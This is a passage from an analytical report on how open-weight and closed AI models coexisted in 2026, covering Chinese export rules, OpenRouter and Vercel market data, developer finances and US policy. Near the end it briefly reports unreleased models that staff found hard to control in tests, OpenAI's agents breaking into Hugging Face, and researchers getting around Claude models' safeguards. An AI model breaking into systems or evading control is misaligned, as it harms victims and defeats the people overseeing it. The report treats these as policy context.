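If the developer used the more sensitive category of "core data", it may not export the model at all.

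The compute condition may matter least. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of that amount, though newer models are larger. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below it, but Rong counts it among the top ten. The weights of all three models fall outside the controls because they are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it is not exempt because it is closed.

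The exemption can't cover a new model, since its weights are not public until the company releases them. The ministry promised automatic licences for new models, and expects to grant them practically as soon as a company applies (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 央视新闻, 2026). Companies that run models in their own data centres abroad also get automatic licences. Companies need no licence to sell access through an API, a website or an app, even if the model is on the list.

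These rules give developers a small additional reason to publish weights. Suppose a foreign bank wants to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers. The developer needs an ordinary export licence to sell the bank a private copy, but gets an automatic licence if it publishes the weights for everyone.

The Manus case, which Rong thinks helped to prompt the controls, helps explain this. Manus, an agent start-up, developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. The sale would have given an American company control of the technology, whereas an open release leaves Chinese companies free to keep using it.

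### What the controls mean for future releases

The ministries accepted comments on the rules until 15 November and do not seem to have published a final list by early December. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The registration form has fields for the recipient, the country and the expected value of the export, which are hard to fill in for a file that anyone in the world can download.

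Companies seem to have been able to register. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open-source releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, could not confirm this independently. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, easily one of the world's top ten models, 19 days after the requirement began. The interim rules therefore did not stop the release of even the strongest Chinese model.

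Officials could tighten the controls without changing the basic system. Once companies have to apply before each release, officials can delay applications or end automatic approval. The most likely reason they would do this is concern about hacking. The draft bans the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and requires a licence for AI tools that help find security flaws. A strong general-purpose model can do some of both, and it isn't clear how officials would classify it.

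A government ban on publishing the best new weights would also remove the competition that now discourages each Chinese developer from closing its models. If Moonshot closes alone, its foreign users can switch to new open models from DeepSeek or Z.ai. If the ban covered every developer, each could sell access abroad without competing against a free new Chinese model of the same strength.

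## Can both kinds of developer pay for their next model?

Both kinds of developer can pay for their next models for now, but few could do so from sales alone. Anthropic came close in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI spent about twice what it took in. Open developers earn and spend far less, and most depend on investors or a parent company. Their market share has grown quickly, though more by usage than by revenue.

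### A fifth of the use and a twenty-fifth of the money

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tracked daily use on the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025. They estimated revenue by multiplying the tokens each model processed by its list price, using the lowest price when several hosts offered the same model. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue, because an average closed token cost about six times as much as an open one. In the week of 14 September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on models from DeepSeek, the highest-earning open family.

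OpenRouter handled just under 1% of all paid inference at the time. The data leave out chatbot subscriptions, models adapted by customers, and models run on people's own machines. Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter's customers are keener than most to try unfamiliar models, so open models may have had an even smaller share of the wider market. But counting local use would raise their share, and nobody knows how much local use there is.

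Many customers seemed to be wasting money. Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that cost more than an available open model and scored lower on benchmarks. Moving the users of those models to the open alternatives would have cut average prices by over 70%. If the whole market resembled OpenRouter, customers would have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching.

That figure is probably too high, because it was calculated as if only price and benchmark scores mattered. Nagle and Yue used public benchmarks, and open models tend to do worse on private ones, so some closed models that looked like bad value may have been better.

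### Open models took the volume in 2026

According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open models' share of the tokens processed on OpenRouter rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, but closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending.

The cloud company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, which passes requests from customers' software to many developers' models. In June, open models accounted for 29% of its tokens and just under 4% of spending (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). Their shares rose to 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026), then to 56% and 14% in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). In mid-October, heise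 online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put the open share of tokens above 70%.

The last column of the table shows the ratio of the average price of a closed token to that of an open one, calculated from the two shares.

| Period | Source | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–September 2025 | Nagle and Yue | 21% | 4% | 6 |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 |
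| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | 6 |
| August 2026 | Kitson | 56% | 14% | 8 |
| November 2026 | OpenRouter | 78% | Just over 25% | About 10 |

Vaughan-Nichols (2026) made the same calculation for August in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* and got 7.8. The Vercel rows are approximate because the company values every request at list price, ignoring discounts, and for June and July it counted only four open developers that host their own models.

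The price ratio has not narrowed, even though open models have become much better. One reason is that people use the cheapest open models most. In the week to 7 December, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens and the far stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro processed 5 trillion, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, processed almost 10 trillion, about twice as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model near the frontier.

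The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, put the median closed list price at 5.6 times the median open one and found no measurable change in that ratio since 2023. Changes in which models customers choose could therefore explain most of the movement in the table.

Closed developers earned more on OpenRouter even as they lost share. Total spending there grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026. Even if all the spending in January went to closed models, customers were spending about six times as much on them by November. The average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 to $0.14 over the same months. *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a summary of OpenRouter's annual report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes 28% of that fall to the move to open models and 33% to the reuse of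 stored input, which developers sell at a discount.

Both services attract programmers who like to compare models, but most companies buy AI in other ways. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that in July only 6.1% of American businesses that pay for AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January.

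OpenRouter is also small. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's annualised revenue was $140 million in July. It charged customers a 5.5% fee in late 2025. If that fee still applied and brought in all of its revenue, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through OpenRouter. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter. Open models' share of total market revenue is therefore probably well below a quarter.

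### Why pay eight times as much for a small lead?

A small difference in reliability becomes a large one over a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13%.

Whether this justifies a higher price depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose an attempt costs $8 with the closed model and $1 with the open one, and customers retry until an attempt succeeds. The closed model then costs about $22 per finished task and the open one under $8. But if checking each attempt also takes $20 worth of a programmer's time, the closed model costs about $77 per finished task and the open one $158. Real agents can detect and fix some of their mistakes, which makes the difference smaller.

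Spending on Vercel's gateway fits this explanation. In June, Anthropic received 61% of all spending but at least 72% in coding, back-office work and app generation, where Vercel considers mistakes costly. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in coding, yet Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Programmers seem to send easy work to cheap models and difficult work to expensive ones. But Anthropic has built its business around coding, so its products may also explain some of its share there.

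OpenRouter's figures are harder to reconcile with it. In January, customers whose use looked automated paid $1.00 per million tokens, while those whose use looked human paid $0.82. By November, the automated users paid $0.12 and the human ones $0.41. Part of the difference comes from discounts for stored input, because agents reread the same material many times. Even so, a long task evidently isn't enough by itself to make people buy the best model.

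The lead may also be worth paying for only on some tasks. Mozilla calculates that open models become able to handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. In its September comparison, both kinds could handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and neither could handle tasks longer than about twelve. Customers had a reason to pay for the closed model's extra ability only on tasks in between. That range moves up as models improve, so closed developers need customers who keep bringing them longer tasks.

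Closed models' lead is substantial in some kinds of work. Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3 on an expert-graded test of professional work, which means it should win about 63% of direct comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. A lawyer with a very long contract would notice that difference, even if both models did equally well on short questions.

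Customers pay for more than the model itself. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They credit Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and add that benchmarks are a poor substitute for real tasks. One company's preference is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the large amount programmers spend on Claude.

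Support and legal compliance are probably weaker reasons to pay a closed developer than people assume. Closed developers offer security certification and privacy terms for health data as standard. But in Mozilla's survey of programmers, those who had given up on open models were no more likely than those still using them to name compliance or cost as a reason. They complained more about operating the models. That difficulty might stop a company from running a model itself, but a host such as Fireworks takes over most of the work, so it doesn't explain why the company would pay Anthropic instead.

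Switching costs explain little of the premium on these services, where changing models takes one line of code. Vercel reports that three in four teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July moved at least a tenth of their use to different models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) puts the half-life of models on Vercel's gateway at six weeks. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* finds that heavy users spread their work over more than 30 models on average and show no loyalty to particular open developers.

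An export-control order took Claude Fable 5 off the market for most of June. When it returned on 1 July, its daily volume recovered almost exactly to the old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. In August, nine in ten of the teams using it cut back, and more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5 than to any other model. These customers could switch away from Fable 5, and many still chose Anthropic.

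### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) takes the figure from a securities filing. The company had made an operating profit in the second quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

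Anthropic's net loss was much larger than its operating loss, at $23.3 billion. Most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The charge was not spending on chips or staff, so the operating loss is a better guide to whether Anthropic's sales can support its research.

OpenAI's position looks weaker. It reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales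 through partners such as cloud companies in full. An Axios report from October suggests that OpenAI's figure would be about $20 billion higher if it counted sales the same way.

Both companies are buying computing for future models and for customers they expect to win, so their losses don't show that open models are ruining them. A company that grows twelvefold in a year can reasonably spend more than it earns. The danger is in their future spending commitments. Anthropic's filing lists about $895 billion of these, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

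### Fixed bills and a price ceiling

Open models limit what a closed developer can charge for its lead, but its commitments do not shrink when that limit falls.

In an invented example, a job costs the customer $1 with an open model, and the closed model's better work is worth another $7 to them. The closed developer can charge up to $8. If running the job costs the developer $2, up to $6 is left for training and other fixed costs. Then a better open model appears, also at $1, and the closed model's advantage shrinks to $3. The closed developer can now charge at most $4, which leaves $2, so it must sell three times as many jobs to cover the same fixed costs.

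A contract for computing leaves the developer some flexibility, since it can use the same chips to serve customers or to train models. But it still has to pay for them if customers don't come. A falling price doesn't hurt the developer if its running costs fall by the same amount. If the job's running cost drops from $2 to 50 cents and the price also drops by $1.50, the developer still earns $6 above running costs. Competition from open models hurts because it can lower the price without lowering the developer's costs.

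The limit did not seem to constrain Anthropic much in the summer. Its average token cost 3.4 times as much as other developers' tokens in June and 4.4 times as much in July, even as open models gained share. Part of the rise came from the return of the expensive Fable 5, and part from other developers' customers choosing cheaper models. Anthropic still received 64% of the gateway's spending in August.

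There have been some signs of pressure since then. Opus 5 costs about half as much per token as Fable 5, so Anthropic kept many of its customers in August but earned less from each token. On OpenRouter, spending has grown more slowly than use since early October. Customers may just be managing their bills better, but a company with $895 billion of commitments needs spending to rise, and it gains nothing from extra use if customers pay another company to run DeepSeek's models.

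### How open developers pay for training

Open developers earn money most directly by selling access to their own models. DeepSeek has pursued volume, with 46% of open models' use on OpenRouter over the year but only 31% of the spending on them. Moonshot and Z.ai charge more. In July, customers of Vercel's gateway paid over eleven times as much per token for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as for DeepSeek's models. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open models' share of spending that month, so a strong open model can earn its developer money even though anyone may host it. The amounts are still small, since Moonshot's share of all spending on the gateway was 2.3%.

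Two open developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have published accounts because they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Neither company's sales could have paid for its research. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, earned revenue of about 191 million yuan ($27 million) in the first half of 2025 and spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research, over eight times as much, according to its prospectus. MiniMax's prospectus reports revenue of $53 million for the first nine months of 2025 and research spending of about $180 million.

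Little of that income came from selling access to models. Zhipu earned about 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, and MiniMax earned about 70% from its apps. Sales have grown since, and a price rise and higher use in early 2026 may have multiplied Zhipu's API income by nine. But even if its API income had been nine times larger in 2025, with its other revenue unchanged, its total revenue would have covered only about a quarter of its research spending.

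Alibaba and Amazon can pay for models with money from their other businesses, including cloud computing. Independent companies need investors, and some Chinese ones also get state money. The $15 billion that DeepSeek reportedly raised in October is about three times OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute in 2024. That money should last DeepSeek longer than it would last OpenAI, because companies following the leaders need much less training compute.

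The Open Source Initiative warns that the makers of widely used open models may lack the resources to sustain them, since open models have 20% of use and 4% of revenue, the same shares that Nagle and Yue found in 2025. The imbalance was smaller on OpenRouter by November 2026, when open models received more than a quarter of the money, but their developers had to share that income with other companies that host the models.

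### Hosts, and who gets the money

A host has no training to pay for, so it keeps whatever it charges above its running costs, but it faces many competitors. In 2025, only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5 on OpenRouter, while sixteen companies sold DeepSeek-V3. Hosts compete partly by writing software that gets more answers out of each chip. OpenRouter's list of hosts and developers selling access grew from 78 to 131 over the year, so competition is probably getting tougher.

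Hosts can avoid some price competition by selling help with customised models, because a company that has trained Kimi further on its own data can't buy the identical product elsewhere for less. Lambert (2026) reports in *How big is the open model economy today?* that by early November Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models, more than double the summer's volume. He expects its daily total to be well above 100 trillion, but cautions that such figures come from companies promoting themselves.

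Those volumes bring in less money than their size suggests. OpenRouter's November figures imply an average price of about 5 cents per million tokens for open models. At that price, 100 trillion tokens a day would earn about $1.7 billion a year, a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter. Customised models probably cost more, and large cloud companies host open models without publishing the volumes, so the size of the business is very uncertain.

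Almost none of this money reaches the developer if the licence is permissive. Under agreements Moonshot has proposed, large hosts of Kimi K3 would pay it up to 30% of their revenue from the model. Suppose running K3 costs every company $1 per million tokens. Without a royalty, competition could push the price down to about $1. With a 30% royalty, a host would have to charge at least $1.43 to cover its costs, because it keeps 70% of the price.

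At a price of $1.43 per million tokens, Moonshot earns 43 cents whether it serves the customer itself and covers the running cost, or collects a 30% royalty from a host that does. A company short of chips can use such a licence to earn income from its competitors' computers, but only if customers will pay the extra 43 cents for K3 instead of using a model with no royalty.

### What bond prices reveal about investors' expectations

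Government bond prices also reflect investors' expectations. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, measured how yields on long-term American bonds moved around the releases of 23 open and 24 closed models from late 2022 to 2025. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. In theory, yields should rise if people expect much faster growth or think a catastrophe is more likely, because both make saving for the distant future less worthwhile.

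The study compared yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open release. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found a large total fall in yields, but almost all the models in it were closed.

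The difference did not depend much on how good the model was, how far it lagged the frontier or, among open models, whether a Chinese company had made it. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects. Both expectations would be about the economy as a whole, and neither implies that open or closed developers can pay for their next model.

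The result could also be a coincidence. There were only a few dozen releases, many close together, and the method assumes that their dates were unrelated to other news that moves bonds. The difference between open and closed releases held up best in Björkegren's checks, while the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. Share prices are more directly relevant to the developers' finances. Shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI may have done worse around open releases than around closed ones, especially in 2023 and 2024, but those results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

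## What could end the coexistence of open and closed models?

Coexistence would end if closed developers could no longer charge for having more capable models, or if open developers lost the money or the legal freedom to publish strong ones. Most of the shocks foreseeable in December 2026 would change the capability lag or the price of AI long before they drove either side out of the market. A government limit on publishing the strongest weights is the most direct threat, but weaker open models would still be in use.

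### Closed developers stop selling their best models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that these models are difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Many employees no longer think the companies can release them safely, and some want to keep future frontier models for internal use. In one publicly known case, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

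If closed developers withheld their best models, open models would look closer to the frontier than they are. Suppose the best closed model on sale scores 100 and the best open one 92, and that open developers close a quarter of the gap each month by copying. Closed developers then stop releasing new models but keep gaining 2 points a month internally. Open developers can now learn only from the 100-point model, so they gain 2 points in the first month, 1.5 in the second and less each month after that. After six months, the best open model scores 98.6 and the best unreleased one scores 112. The open model's gap to the best closed model on sale has shrunk from 8 points to 1.4, but its gap to the best unreleased model has grown to 13.4.

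Open developers would lose the outputs they could have distilled. They would still learn what is possible whenever a company announced a result, as with the Riemann hypothesis, but an announcement is a much weaker clue than thousands of worked answers. Anthropic has already moved in this direction with the models it does sell. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how the company stopped users from editing a conversation's history in October, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

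Closed developers would also steadily lose market share if they withheld new models, because they keep customers mainly by releasing better ones. Some people think the companies could avoid this, Mills reports, by keeping the model to themselves and selling products built on it for businesses, science and mathematics. Open models might then take over much of the ordinary market, while closed developers sold work that nobody else could do. Both kinds would survive but compete much less directly.

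The decision to release a model may not be entirely up to the company that makes it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Withholding models may not settle the safety debate either, since Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

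An early sign would be a longer delay between a discovery made with an unreleased model and the sale of a model that could repeat it. Later, an open model might top the public rankings even though open developers had not sped up.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

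The two reports are compatible, because a share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. If people would otherwise have done the 26% themselves, and Claude does it in no time, the research goes $1/(1-0.26) = 1.35$ times as fast. The true gain would be smaller if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, and larger if Claude also helps with the other 74%. DeepMind's position has also become less clear since October. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview that The News International reported in late November that AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

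If only the leader sped up, the gap would grow much more than the lag. Take the earlier example in which the leader gains 2 points a month and the follower gains 1 from its own research and closes a quarter of the gap by copying:

| Leader's research speed | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 2 |
| 1.35 times | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 times | 28 | 3.5 |

The fourfold speed-up would require AI to do 75% of the work under the same assumptions. The lag can't exceed four months in this example, because the follower copies more when there is more to copy. That limit is probably too optimistic, since copying a much better model may take more chips than the follower has, and the leader may not release such a model.

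Followers can automate their research too. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a tiny model, and that OpenAI used its model Sol to cut its serving costs by 20%. But Anthropic's figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so a follower six months behind might have had almost no help from automation in August. This disadvantage would be largest while automation was spreading fastest, and could last longer if leaders also had more chips to run AI researchers on.

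There is little sign of this in public scores so far. If it happened, the closed frontier would rise much faster than the roughly 1.1 ECI points a month it gained in late 2025 and early 2026, and the gap in points would widen before the lag in months did.

### Open developers run out of money or chips

*Open weights are quietly closing up* warns that rising training costs could leave only a few developers in the market. China might merge its AI companies into one or two "superlabs", as it has done with companies in other strategic industries. The essay gives no cost figures and acknowledges that faster hardware could make a good enough model cheaper to train.

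How soon this would happen depends heavily on how fast costs grow. Suppose a follower has $15 billion, the sum DeepSeek reportedly raised in October, and no other income. It spends $500 million on its models in the first year. If the bill triples every year, it will have spent $6.5 billion after three years and won't be able to afford the $13.5 billion it needs for the fourth. If the bill only doubles every year, the money lasts almost five years.

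Chips may become a problem sooner. Chinese companies have trained models on American chips rented in other countries, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users. The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule as part of a wider squeeze, since American developers are also making distillation harder.

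It is too early to see the rule's effect. A training run takes about three months, so Chinese companies can keep publishing models they trained before the rule. Evidence should start to appear in spring 2027, as delayed or smaller flagship models. Enforcement is also uncertain, because companies found workarounds to earlier controls.

Losing Chinese releases would not end coexistence. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available, and the best new open models would come from companies such as Amazon, whose Ergo was about six months behind the closed frontier in early December, so the lag might double. It could grow further because some American open developers have trained on the outputs of Chinese models.

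Customers would notice higher prices. The essay compares open models to generic drugs, which force pharmaceutical companies to cut prices on old treatments and earn their profits from new ones. It argues that many customers would switch to open models if closed developers raised their prices fivefold, and that this threat keeps prices down even for customers who never switch. A six-month-old open model still keeps prices down for routine work, but a lawyer or programmer who needs the best model would have less bargaining power.

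### An open model catches up

An open model that matched the best closed one would do the opposite, leaving closed developers with little to charge for. By Mozilla's calculation from the tests of METR, an independent evaluator, this is not far off. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, but the length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. Since 1.74 is about 0.8 doublings, open models would catch up in

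$$\frac{0.8}{1/3.9 - 1/5.5} \approx 11 \text{ months},$$

or around August 2027 if the count starts with Mozilla's September report.

This forecast deserves little weight, because Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction and Dborin's straight-line forecast has already failed. Mozilla also notes that the gap "resets every release cycle", which fits what happened in the autumn, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the lead and then fell well behind again.

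Even if an open model caught up, parity might not last. A closed developer with a stronger model in reserve could release it and restore its lead. That would pressure companies to release models their own staff consider unsafe. If the closed developers had nothing in reserve and cut back on research for lack of income, followers would have less to copy and would have to make more discoveries themselves, at much greater expense. The open developer would also have a frontier model it could sell, and most theories of AI releases predict that it would then be tempted to keep the next one closed.

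Closed developers have rarely cut the price of a model after launch. If they started cutting prices on their newest models and losing share of spending on programming, where customers pay the most for a more capable model, that would be better evidence than a benchmark score that open models had caught up.

### What Washington considered in 2026

Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The proposals that journalists have described targeted Chinese companies and their models, and none would have outlawed open weights in general. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they go back to 2025. Several involved the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Listing a company would effectively have cut off American access to its models without a licence.

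| When | Proposal | Who considered it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List | Commerce Department | Dropped |
| 2025 | Publish a warning about Chinese AI developers | National Security Agency and Office of the National Cyber Director | Dropped |
| 2025 | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | White House | Dropped |
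| Summer 2025 | Use supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | Commerce Department | Dropped |
| By June 2026 | Put DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on the Entity List | A panel of several agencies, which approved it | On hold |
| July 2026 | Impose sanctions, a blacklist or a ban on American cloud companies doing business with makers of Chinese open models | Susie Wiles (the president's chief of staff), Scott Bessent (head of the Treasury) and Howard Lutnick (head of the Commerce Department) | Set aside for the time being |

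Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped the four proposals of 2025. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held back in June to avoid friction with Beijing. The July debate followed the launch of Kimi K3. *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, attributes the White House's retreat to protests from technology companies. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, lists other ideas from the same period, such as declaring an emergency to restrict business with Chinese models and banning their use in government systems.

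The best-known protest was Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, and deal with unlawful distillation through targeted rules.

On 4 August the administration presented a plan for testing new models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the tests are voluntary and would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, while American open models are exempt. The exemption was a victory for the open side, but it did not cover Chinese models. A source told Axios that officials were still negotiating restrictions on those separately (*What Trump's AI framework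 means for China*, 2026).

"Postponed" might therefore be a better word than "declined". Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" if Chinese companies stole technology through distillation. In the same week, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies, but it had not done so by mid-October. The politics may have shifted again since then. Jensen Huang, the public face of the campaign for open models, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

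A ban on Chinese models would be hard to enforce against people who run them privately, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. Hosting companies are easier to control, and few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 without one. Depending on its wording, a ban on business with Chinese developers might affect Kimi K3 more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, because large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's MIT licence lets anyone host it without dealing with DeepSeek. The stricter licences that help open developers earn money may therefore also make their models easier to block.

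### Safety and competition

In *Our position on open-weights models*, published three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that a capable open model is riskier than an equally capable closed one. His reasons are that safeguards are hard to apply to an open model and that nobody can monitor its use or withdraw it. His strongest example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

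Amodei nevertheless opposes banning American companies from using open models, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses a ban would restrict. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, as well as tighter chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues for going further against Chinese models in particular, citing Kimi K3's strong coding skills and lack of guardrails.

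The signatories of the July letter accept that nobody can control weights after release, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in models they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also argue that open weights keep prices down and stop customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

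Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers if Chinese open models disappeared, and many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software and benefit from cheap models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, although the newspaper reported that it and OpenAI pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Both can be true, because chip controls and action against distillation restrict those rivals without banning open weights.

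The main factual disagreement is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer may differ between fields. A software company that uses an open model to find a flaw can release a fix within days, while developing a vaccine takes far longer, so the signatories' argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. But many organisations install fixes late, and a capable open model could help attackers in the meantime.

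The safety case is much stronger for testing models before publication than for the measures officials debated in July, which would have kept Chinese models away from American businesses while criminals could still download them. The competition case is strong against those measures but weaker against testing only the most capable models, because small companies and universities could still publish most of theirs. However, testing would reach Chinese developers only if Beijing took part, as Amodei acknowledges.

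### After a serious misuse incident

A serious attack carried out with an open model could change these policies within days. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company blocked both models for everyone. Newswav's *‘Dangerous’ AI ban could leave US defenses exposed, experts warn* reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the models' safeguards. An attack that killed people or shut down a power grid would probably lead to stronger measures than that warning did.

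Anthropic could switch its models back on once the government relented. The government could order American hosts and download sites to remove an open model, but copies would remain elsewhere, so officials would have reason to focus on the next model. They could end the exemption from testing or forbid American developers from releasing the weights of models above some level of capability. The exemption already looks conditional, since Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that open models might have to undergo review if their capabilities rose sharply. The Biden administration took a similar position in 2024, when it saw no need to restrict open models for the time being (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*).

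An American ban on new weights would leave Chinese developers as the main source of strong open models. Stopping open models near the frontier would require both the United States and China to act, and China could do so by refusing export licences that it now grants automatically. A virus or an attack on banks could alarm both governments. Weaker models would probably remain legal, so open and closed developers would still coexist, but customers would no longer get a free equivalent of each closed model a few months later.

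The cause of the incident would also matter. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, closed models refused to help the victim but an open one did, which strengthened the argument for open models. Investigators may struggle to establish which model an attacker used, because a model run on a private computer leaves no records with its developer. The first official response would probably be an order to hosts, because the government can issue one immediately, while lawmakers need months to pass a law.

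### Closed developers agree to slow down

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a starting point for shared standards. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had sufficient safeguards, and the limits would change over time.

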